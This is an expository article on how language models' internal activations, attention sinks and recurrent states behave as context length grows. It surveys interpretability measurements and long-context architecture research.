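# How the internal representations of language models change with position in a long context

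## What could accumulate as a model reads, and how it can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for every possible next token. At each of its layers, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. A token's position is its place in the text, counted from the start, so a token at position 100,000 comes after a novel's length of text. *MosaicKV* (2026), a paper on running such models, notes that frontier models now accept a million tokens. Anyone who wants to understand or monitor a model through its activations needs to know whether those late in the text carry more information than the early ones.

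### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most interpretability research describes them in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. A token enters through the embedding, a lookup table that turns it into a vector. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the result at that one position without consulting any other. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then

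h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, so it accumulates over layers. Each token starts from its own embedding and receives the same number of additions regardless of its position. In an 80-layer model, a token receives 160 additions whether it is at position 10 or position 100,000.

Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the current token and all earlier ones, and computes a score for each. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum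 to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and multiplies the average by another matrix to produce its output.

An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so a longer text does not by itself make the output bigger. It does, however, divide the same total weight among more tokens. If the split is even, each token gets a weight of 0.001 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.00001 in a text of 100,000. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) identifies this kind of dilution as one way models get worse in long contexts.

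Most models rescale a copy of the residual stream to a standard size before attention and before the MLP. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that this normalisation makes the next computation depend far more on the vector's direction than on its length. After the last layer, the model normalises once more, scores every entry in the vocabulary with a final matrix, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as p = softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the last activation, LN the normalisation and W the final matrix.

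Processing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows linearly with the length of the text. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that the cache for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, takes up 327,680 bytes per token, which comes to 42 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens and 328 gigabytes for a million. The activation, by contrast, is the same size at every position. In Llama-3-70B, it is 8,192 numbers per layer, or about 16 kilobytes.

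The obvious store of past text is the cache, which is separate from the current token's activation. Because a model can look up an earlier passage when it becomes relevant, it doesn't need to carry that passage in every vector. The cache's growth therefore doesn't show whether the model's load grows too. Evidence for that has to come from the fixed-width vector itself, from where the model attends, or from the computation behind each prediction.

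### Features and the instruments for finding them

Much of this evidence rests on the hypothesis that each feature, such as "this text is in French" or "a quotation is open", corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions that apply. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and showed that they represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active. The features then interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The researchers left open how far these results apply to real models.

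*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the overlap between the directions of two well-represented features shrinks as one over the square root of the model's width. At a width of 8,192, the overlap is roughly 0.011, where 1 would mean the same direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover these directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built at OpenAI. This SAE scores an activation against a large learned dictionary, keeps the k highest-scoring entries, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the activation from what remains. The largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million entries. The number of features active on one token is its L0. This design fixes L0 at k for every position, so a heavier load could show up only as a worse reconstruction. Older designs penalise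 activity without fixing the count, so L0 can vary.

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent quantities a set of activations needs. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, take the activations at one position from many different texts, scale each to length one, and compute

d = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If k directions have equal shares, each λ is 1/k and d comes out as k. If one direction has nearly everything, d is close to 1.

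Two practical tools, probes and steering, also depend on directions. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property such as sentiment from an activation. Steering changes behaviour by altering the activation while the model runs, most simply by adding a multiple of a chosen direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that this works because the residual stream carries the addition forward to every later layer. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations on examples that show the property, then subtract the average on examples that lack it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) also uses this method.

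### Five readings of "representational load"

"Representational load" has no unit or standard test. The phrase could mean at least five different things that researchers measure, and these don't necessarily change together.

| Reading | What one measures | What a steady rise in load would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Vector size | The norm (length) of the activation | Activations get longer with position |
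| Attention spent on sinks | The share of attention going to a token with little content, usually the first | The share drifts steadily, though the expected direction is disputable |
| Active features | L0, on an SAE that lets it vary | More features active per token; if L0 is fixed, worse reconstruction |
| Dimensionality | Intrinsic dimension at one position, across many texts | The estimate climbs with position |
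| Computation | The part of the network's internal traffic needed to reproduce the prediction | Later predictions need more of it |

An activation's size, or norm, is the easiest property to measure and probably the hardest to interpret. Aparin and Gaintseva guess from steering experiments that the norm partly sets how much an activation can represent at a token. But a larger norm alone is weak evidence that an activation represents more, because normalisation removes most of the norm's effect before the next layer computes anything, and in their own tests a probe given only the norm did little better than chance.

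Attention sinks arise because a head's attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and it tends to put it on the first token, the only one visible from every position. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for a task in which the model should act only after a trigger. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task must put nearly all its attention on the sink wherever there is no trigger, while a model without the sum-to-one rule can solve it with no sink. In trained language models, a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than one cut attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

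*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) separates idle sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, from broadcasting sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary size and pass the same content to many tokens. If sink attention is idle, it should fall as the load on the model grows. But more attention to a broadcasting sink means more information is moving. Without the value vectors, the share of attention going to sinks could therefore reflect either idleness or information transfer.

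L0, the number of features active in a single activation, is easy to confuse with intrinsic dimension, which describes a collection of activations. Suppose every activation at position 500 has ten active features, drawn evenly from a pool of 1,000. L0 is then ten, but the intrinsic dimension is close to 1,000. If texts start out similar and then diverge, activations at later positions draw on a larger pool of features, so the dimension rises even though no single token has more active features.

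The arithmetic per token always grows with position, because each new query is compared with more keys, but it is an open question how much of that arithmetic affects the prediction. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) represent the model's computation as a graph in which each edge is one contribution to a residual stream. They keep only the largest contributions and record how far the predicted probabilities shift. Repeating this at many cut-offs gives a curve of error against the share of edges kept. They define computation density as the area under this curve, which is low when a few edges are enough to approximate the original probabilities.

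The graph grows with the text, so a constant share of its edges means a larger number of edges in a longer text. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer already gives about five million edges. Computation may not rise along with the other measures, because more context can make the next word easier to guess. *Sparse or Dense?* reports that density often falls as context grows.

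### Why size and count come apart

A small calculation shows how two of these readings can diverge. Take k active features, each a direction of length one, nearly perpendicular to the others and present with the same strength a. The squared length of their sum is k·a² plus small terms from the overlaps, so

norm ≈ a·√k.

The norm is 10a with 100 features and 20a with 400, so quadrupling the number of features only doubles the norm. At a width of 8,192, overlaps of random sign typically change the squared norm by less than 2%. This scaling would not hold if the features systematically pointed the same way.

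The next layer in effect normalises the vector to length one. Each feature's share becomes 1/√k, which is 0.1 for 100 features and 0.05 for 400. This removes the doubling in length but leaves every feature half as strong. Anything that reads one feature also picks up interference from its overlaps with all the others, which under the same assumptions adds up to about 0.011 in both cases. The signal therefore falls from about nine times the interference to about four and a half.

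The norm can also double with no new features if each existing feature doubles in strength, and the number of features can quadruple at constant norm if the strength of each one halves. We therefore can't infer the number of features from a plot of activation norm against position. An SAE count can miss features that are too weak to pass the cut-off, so it can be too low where the vector contains the most features.

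### Three confounds

Any of the five measures can drift with position for reasons that have nothing to do with accumulated context.

The kind of text can also change with position. The 5,000th token in a dataset can come only from a document at least that long, which favours books and code over news items and comments. Late stretches may also hold reference lists or appendices. In *Sparse or Dense?*, predicting rarer words took denser computation, so a late run of unusual names could be mistaken for an effect of position. Lubana and colleagues compare their results with a baseline in which they shuffle the positions within each text. This gives a flat line to judge a trend against, but it cannot separate the effect of position from that of the kind of text, because shuffling removes both. A better control holds the passage fixed and varies how much text precedes it. Synthetic text is another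 option. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) builds sequences from random tokens with a repeating 200-token string, so that length can change while the source stays the same, but these sequences don't resemble anything people write.

Contexts longer than those used in training are a separate problem, for both the model and the SAE. A model that was never trained on position 50,000 may behave oddly there simply because the position is new. An SAE may likewise do badly beyond the context length it was trained on, which was only 64 tokens in all of Gao and colleagues' experiments. If such an SAE reconstructs the activation at the 5,000th token poorly, the activation may contain more features or may just be unlike the SAE's training data, and we can't tell which from the reconstruction error alone.

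The first token can attend only to itself, and in many models it is always the same start marker, so its activation never varies. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured its norm in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B at about 593 on all eight prompts tried, some 14 times the typical norm of later tokens. Including it raises the average norm over the first ten positions to about 97, against 42 for ordinary tokens. A plot in blocks of ten would then show activations shrinking by more than half after the first block, only because later blocks don't contain the outlier. Leaving out the first token usually fixes this, but McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position can differ between training runs of the same model, so they look for the token with the largest activations instead of assuming it is the first.

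## Whether activations get larger with position

In most transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows from one layer to the next. In measurements so far, it mostly does not grow from one token to the next. The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse because both would look like information accumulating.

### Growth from layer to layer

In 2023, two interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and measured the norm of the residual stream at every layer. The norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. It also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers in most of the other models they tried, though in some EleutherAI models it fell through part of the network.

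The residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, so its norm tends to grow with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes that these outputs are perpendicular to one another and equally long, in which case the norm grows as the square root of the number of outputs. The developers divide the stream by that square root to keep its norm level. Exponential growth is faster and requires each layer's output to grow along with the stream. An output perpendicular to the stream has to be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, because √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 1.045, while an output pointing the same way as the stream has to be only 4.5% as long. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also finds exponential growth across models, and attributes it to outputs that are roughly aligned with the stream.

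The 2023 researchers guessed that the growth helps a model get rid of old information. A layer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, so its input doesn't show how long a vector it would have to subtract to cancel something. It is easier to write new information slightly larger, so that the old information's share of the stream shrinks. If something is written at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL and then left unchanged, its share of the vector's length falls to about a fifth of the original by layer 41. The researchers also traced at least part of the growth to the weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grew with layer number at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produced exponentially growing outputs even when given normalised random vectors.

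A model applies the same weights at every position, so growth that comes from the weights lengthens the vectors of both the 10th and the 100,000th token. Growth also depends on the model's design. The architecture in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds each update at a right angle to the residual stream and in a controlled amount, which cut the norm about 120-fold in one model. A fair comparison of positions therefore has to use the same layer of the same model.

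### Norms across positions

Aparin and Gaintseva made this comparison in June 2026 as groundwork for their steering experiments. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten collections of text, including news, short stories, biomedical questions and code. They measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norm divided by its average. These are the coefficients three-quarters of the way through each model, averaged over the ten collections.

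| Model | Generated tokens | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.7% | 7.7% | 220.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.4% | 6.0% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 8.8% | 149.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 8.8% | 126.1% |

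The outlier at the first token can produce most of the large apparent effect of position in the figures for all prompt tokens. If the first token in a 100-token prompt has norm 14 and the rest have norm 1, a ratio like the one in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, the coefficient of variation of the norms is 114%. When Aparin and Gaintseva measured each position separately, the spread between texts leveled off after the first few tokens.

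Generated tokens are the better test because they come after the anomalous start. In most of the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), the average norm at a given layer was nearly constant from one generated token to the next. The pooled coefficients also limit how large a steady drift could be. If norms rose linearly and nothing else varied, their standard deviation would be the total rise divided by √12. For Qwen2.5-7B, the pooled coefficient of 11% therefore limits a steady rise between the first generated token and the last to at most 38% of the average, and the rise would be that large only if position explained all of the variation.

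Two models don't fit this picture well. Gemma's norms vary much more between texts. For the last prompt token, the coefficient was 17% on biomedical questions and 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because Gemma's architecture normalises the output of each attention and MLP step as well as the input. Such variation makes a trend with position harder to detect and the choice of texts more important, but it isn't itself evidence of a trend.

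The other exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at 89.6% on generated tokens against 12.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Both have the same architecture and size, so the difference must come from the extra training or from the text each one writes. Aparin and Gaintseva describe the base model as less stable when it generates without constraints, with the largest spread in its later layers. The flat profile may therefore not hold for base models.

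It is also unclear how far the flat profile extends. The continuations in Aparin and Gaintseva's steering tests were 128 tokens long, and nobody seems to have published comparable profiles for transformers at 100,000 tokens. A drift too slow to notice over a few hundred tokens could add up over a very long conversation.

### What averaging does to the output of attention

There is a theoretical reason to expect one part of the activation to shrink. Write an attention head's weighted average of value vectors as o = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. Consider a single coordinate, and suppose that the values at different tokens are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying a term by aⱼ multiplies its variance by aⱼ², so

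Var(o) = σ² · (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

If attention is spread evenly over n tokens, each weight is 1/n. The squared weights then add up to 1/n, so the variance is σ²/n. This is 0.01σ² with 100 tokens and 0.0001σ² with 10,000, so the typical size of the coordinate falls by a factor of ten, from 0.1σ to 0.01σ.

Real text breaks the independence assumption. Tokens in one document share a language, a subject and a style, so their value vectors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

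Var(o) = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)(a₁² + … + aₙ²)].

If the value vectors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the variance of the output can't fall below 0.1σ². It drops by 8%, from 0.109σ² at 100 tokens to 0.100σ² at 10,000, compared with 99% when the vectors are independent. The calculation also assumes that the value vectors have mean zero. If they share a nonzero mean, the output approaches that mean as the text gets longer, so its norm doesn't go to zero.

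Attention in trained models is usually uneven, which also weakens the result. If a head keeps half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly, the sum of squared weights barely changes, from 0.2525 at 100 tokens to 0.2500 at 10,000. But the token needs a larger lead in score to keep half the weight as the text grows. Under softmax with n tokens, its score must exceed all the others by ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 at 100 tokens and 9.2 at 10,000. If the lead stays at 4.6, the token's weight drops from 50% to about 1%, and the variance drops from 0.25σ² to 0.0002σ².

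*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a general version of this argument. With softmax at a fixed temperature, attention weights shrink in inverse proportion to the length of the text, even on the tokens with the highest scores. An alternative called α-entmax can set low weights to exactly zero, and keeps a weight of 1/k on each of k relevant tokens however long the text is. Peaked attention in an ordinary model therefore keeps the output from shrinking only if the gaps between scores widen as the text gets longer.

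*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval at the scale of a million tokens to the same spreading of attention. One remedy it studies adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator. A head whose best scores fall below that constant then produces only a small output, and this happens more often in long texts. In a model with this change, a smaller attention output late in a text could simply mean that the head scored no token as relevant.

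Chi, Fan and colleagues first derived the 1/n result in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023), for a network with random weights and no positional embeddings, the vectors that mark where each token is. Attention in such a network is nearly even, so the variance of the output at position n is proportional to 1/n. A classifier could read a token's position from the activations even without positional embeddings. After the researchers trained a model of this type on web text, its lowest layer still followed the predicted curve over 512 tokens. The higher layers did not, and Chi and colleagues suggest that these rely more on meaning than on position.

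Their numbers also show how the residual connection limits the shrinkage with position. In the untrained network, each coordinate of the token's own embedding has variance 0.0004, and attention adds about 0.094/m at position m. By this formula, the length of the combined vector falls by a third between positions 100 and 512, but by only another 16% from there to position 10,000, because by then most of the vector is the embedding, which doesn't depend on position.

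In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) looked for the effect in Llama-3.2-1B, a trained model with positional encoding. For each of several lengths N, they measured how much one coordinate of the first layer's attention output varied across 100 sequences. With random tokens and the positional encoding switched off, the standard deviation fell roughly as N^(−0.5), which matches the 1/n law for the variance. With the encoding on, and also with ordinary sentences, the standard deviation still clearly declined but no longer matched the law. Chi and colleagues had also found the best match in the first layer. Because the measurement covers only one coordinate in that layer, it is weak evidence about the middle and late layers, where researchers usually place probes and steering vectors.

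As a remedy, Li and colleagues normalise the output immediately after attention. They tested this in a toy model with one layer, one head and no residual connection, trained on sequences of up to 16 items. At 4,096 items, normalising raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.2% at finding the largest item and from 38.7% to 44.1% at dictionary look-up. The gains held up over 100 training runs, but they are small compared with the fall from about 99% at 16 items. Normalising restores the vector's length but not the differences that averaging removed. Even with normalisation, individual coordinates varied less from one input to the next as the sequences got longer.

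All of this is consistent with the flat norms that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, because attention supplies only part of the residual stream. If the attention output makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length and is roughly perpendicular to the rest, removing it shortens the activation by only about 5%. The attention output could therefore shrink a lot over a long text while barely changing the norm of the whole activation.

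### Layers that add instead of averaging

Some recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep no cache of past tokens. In linear attention, the simplest kind, each head has a matrix S, called its state. For every token it adds the product of the key and the value to S, and it reads the matrix with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

The state has d_k rows and d_v columns, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the keys and values. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 for both, so the state has 16,384 numbers per head at both position 10 and position 100,000. A purely recurrent model has no cache, so its state has to hold whatever the model will need later.

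It also has a limit. Suppose the head has stored n pairs of keys and values, with all keys of length one, and now reads the state with the key kᵢ. The result is

Sᵀkᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ.

The first term is the value being retrieved, and the sum is interference from the other pairs. For arbitrary values, the interference disappears only if kᵢ is perpendicular to every other key. At most d_k keys can be perpendicular to one another, so a head with d_k = 128 can hold 128 associations without interference, and the 129th key has to overlap with some of the others. A better writing method only needs the keys to be linearly independent, but at most d_k keys can be. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves the related result that after t tokens, the rank of a d × d state is at most the smaller of t and d. With d = 128, this bound stops increasing after the 128th token.

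The interference builds up gradually. Two random keys in 128 dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/128 on average. If the values are independent and equally long, then after 128 other writes the interference is about as large as the signal, and after 10,000 it is nearly nine times as large.

Softmax attention effectively divides by the number of tokens, but plain linear attention doesn't, so the norm of its state S grows too. If the writes are independent and have equal norm, the squared norm of S is proportional to the number of tokens n, so the norm grows tenfold between 100 and 10,000 tokens. Over the same range, the output of evenly spread softmax attention shrinks tenfold in norm.

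Newer designs restrain the growth in two ways. The delta rule first removes whatever the state holds under the current key and then writes the new value:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

When β = 1, reading the state with kₜ after the update returns exactly vₜ, so the new value replaces the old one instead of being added to it. The second method is a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number slightly below one at each step. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used design, combines both methods.

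A forget gate keeps the state's norm from growing without limit, but the norm can take thousands of tokens to level off. In plain linear attention with a constant gate of 0.999, the norm levels off at about 22 times the norm of a single write, and the squared norm reaches 95% of its final value after about 1,500 tokens. With a gate of 0.9999, the norm levels off at about 71 times that of a single write, and the squared norm takes about 15,000 tokens to reach 95%. A model needs a gate closer to one to remember for longer, so its state also keeps growing for longer.

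Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* that the expected norm stays below a fixed bound at every position under their variant of the delta rule. The proof assumes that tokens are drawn independently from one distribution, which is not true of text. Their retrieval tests are more informative about capacity. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and tested whether the models could find a sentence hidden in ordinary prose. A Gated DeltaNet model found it 96% of the time at 4,000 tokens, 46% at 8,000 and 18% at 16,000, so much of the drop came within the training length. In another version of the task, where the filler was a few sentences repeated many times, the same model scored 99% at 16,000 tokens. This fits the capacity argument, because repeated sentences add few new associations, but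 the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### When a growing state does harm

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) gives the clearest measurements of state norm against position. It studies Mamba-2, a recurrent model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The model updates its state by hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where Aₜ controls forgetting and Bₜ controls writing. In the 130-million-parameter version, the norm of the state kept rising after position 2,048, and by position 8,192 the standard deviation of the state's entries had almost doubled. Independent writes with no forgetting would give a factor of √4 = 2, because the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number of tokens. The overall growth is therefore close to pure accumulation, though it comes from particular layers and heads rather than evenly from the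 whole model.

Mamba-2's predictions also get worse beyond the training length, and the larger state may be the cause. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this with an intervention they call state passing. Training sequences normally start with a state of zero. With state passing, a random 10% still do, and the rest start with the final state from another sequence. After 100 steps of this extra training, about 0.02% of the original amount of training, Mamba-2 models of all the sizes tested could process sequences of 32,000 tokens without their predictions getting worse in the usual way.

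The repaired model had a higher state norm than the original at almost every position, so the size of the state wasn't the problem. But the distribution of its states no longer shifted much after position 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that recurrent models fail on long texts because they reach states unlike any that occurred in training.

Two weaker interventions support this. Starting from plain random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model a little and did nothing for the two larger ones. Noise with the mean and variance of real final states repaired the 780-million-parameter model but not the 1.3-billion-parameter one. If only the norm mattered, noise of the right size should have been enough, but the largest model apparently also needed states with realistic structure.

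They also measured how much the earliest tokens still affected the output by comparing the prediction from the full text with the prediction after cutting off the beginning. Removing the first tokens of an 8,192-token text changed the original 1.3-billion-parameter model's prediction a lot, but changed it much less after state passing. The original model's state carried more influence from the distant past, but this influence interfered with how the model handled recent text, so it was not useful memory.

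### Hybrid models

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu left hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with full attention, to later work, and by 2026 several widely used models had this design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that the model keeps some layers of full attention because a fixed-size state can hardly reproduce exact look-up of individual tokens. In such a model, the memory of the attention layers grows with the text, while the memory of the recurrent layers stays the same size.

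Zhang and colleagues examined Gated DeltaNet-2, which gives each coordinate of the key its own erase gate. Training on 64,000-token sequences sometimes failed because numbers in the state became too large for the computer to represent. This ended two of the four runs that trained a hybrid from scratch and three of the four that continued training an existing one. When the researchers replayed a sequence from one failed run, the norm of the state grew until it overflowed at token 52,736. Ordinary Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, a related design, showed no such growth on the corresponding replay.

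The state can grow because the model uses one direction to read what it should erase and a slightly different direction to subtract it. Suppose the state is a single vector of length one, perpendicular to the current key. Erasing should leave this vector unchanged, but the mismatch adds a component of size γ along the key, which raises the squared length from 1 to 1 + γ². If later tokens amplify the same direction, the growth compounds. Starting from a norm of one, an average increase of 0.17% per token is enough to exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number by token 52,736.

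To separate this from real accumulation, Zhang and colleagues let the model write only during the first 64 tokens. After that, the states of the two other designs decayed, while the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing. In the failed run, nearly all of the state's energy (its squared norm) had collapsed into one direction well before the overflow, so the state could hold less and less even as its norm grew. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a larger norm means more content. The training loss showed little sign of the problem, and one run finished normally although an entry in its state had passed 10³⁶.

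Their repair makes the two directions the same and limits how much the model can write, so the norm can grow no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the average score at 128,000 tokens rose from 4.8 to 11.6 out of 100 in the purely recurrent model, but only from 8.6 to 8.8 in the hybrid. The hybrid's full attention may have been compensating for the damaged state, although scores this low make the comparison weak.

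In finished hybrids, the norm of the state is a poor measure of content for a different reason. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) looked at five production models with 30 billion to more than 300 billion parameters. In the median Gated DeltaNet head of one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a single direction holds 85% of the state's energy. This direction appears whatever the prompt, even if it is random tokens. The remaining 15% holds what the head has read, and a median of six directions hold 90% of that energy. If the energy of that content doubled and the fixed direction stayed the same, the norm of the state would rise by only 7%.

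A change in the state's norm may not reach the residual stream. In the Qwen3.5 hybrids, according to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), the layer normalises what it reads from the state, then applies a gate and a final matrix to produce its output. Doubling every number in the state would leave the normalised vector essentially unchanged. Anyone who tracks only activation norms could therefore miss a steadily growing state, and would have to record the state itself to detect the growth.

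## Attention sinks and how attention is shared over a long context

The first token is the main exception to the flat norms of ordinary transformers, and it usually receives far more attention than any other token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token of a 15-billion-parameter model received an average of 46.7% of attention across layers, and as much as 83% in one layer. Whether this attention moves information depends on how the attention sink forms and what the first token's activation contains.

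### What happens when the sink disappears

Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023, while looking for an efficient way to run models on long streams of text. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe the discovery in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Keeping only the most recent tokens in the key-value cache worked until the first few tokens dropped out. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, then rose by orders of magnitude. Permanently keeping the first four tokens in the cache solved the problem, even though these tokens carry almost no meaning.

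Losing a meaningless token can do so much damage because softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. Deleting a token with weight s therefore multiplies all the others by 1/(1 − s). The other weights double if the sink had half of a head's attention, and grow almost sixfold if it had 83%. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream then adds a large mixture of unrelated text.

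Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, saw a similar failure in a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B when they set coordinates of the first token's activation to zero before attention in the later layers. Zeroing a tenth of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, but zeroing all of them cut it to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with all the coordinates zeroed, it scored 62.2, so most of the drop came from removing the sink from a model that had learned to rely on it.

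### How a sink forms

Because the first token can attend only to itself, attention applies the same fixed linear operation to it whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens next in several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, this operation turns the first token's activation towards a particular direction s, and the MLP in the second of 32 layers strongly amplifies whatever lies along s. For a few coordinates, the MLP's output is approximately

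output ≈ λ(s·h)²,

where h is the normalised activation, s has length one and λ is a large constant. At this model's width of 4,096, normalisation gives h a squared length of 4,096. If h points in a random direction, (s·h)² is about 1 on average. If h has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with s, it is about 3,300. The MLP therefore writes enormous values for the first token and ordinary ones for almost every other token. These few huge coordinates are called massive activations.

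Shi and colleagues found the same kind of jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The first token's activation is about as large as those of other tokens until that layer, where it grows by a factor of several hundred. The MLP produces most of this growth. The normalisation just before the MLP also contributes, because its learned scaling factors are largest for coordinates in which the first token is already strong. Attention sinks become prominent in layer 8.

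The residual stream then carries the large values forward. In Llama-3.2-3B, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, the first token's norm is 1.1 at the embedding, 20 after the first layer and 594 by layer 5. It stays at that level until at least layer 20 and falls to 248 by the last layer. Sun and colleagues attribute the plateau to the middle layers, whose additions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. They attribute the fall to one or a few blocks near the end that write similar values with the opposite sign.

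Normalisation makes this large vector nearly the same in every text. Suppose two of its 4,096 coordinates have size 1,000 and all the others have size 1. After normalisation, the two large coordinates are about 45 and the others about 0.045. In an ordinary token, the others would stay near 1, so anything specific to the sink token is now about 22 times smaller. Attention computes its keys from the normalised vector, so the sink's key is also nearly the same in every text. Some heads learn queries that match this key better than they match most ordinary keys, and these heads attend to the sink unless another token scores higher.

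The last part of the mechanism is the sink token's small value vector. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the text they examined, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. The head therefore adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

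It is less clear whether a token becomes a sink because it comes first or because of which token it is. In the seven models Sun and colleagues checked, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but rarely did so later. Full stops and newlines can also produce them, because some early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* suggests that the token itself matters more. Moving the start marker of Llama-3.2-1B to position 8 created a sink there. One head gave the marker 92% of its attention, although another still gave 59% to position 0. Replacing the marker with an uncommon word in first position reduced the sink to under 5%.

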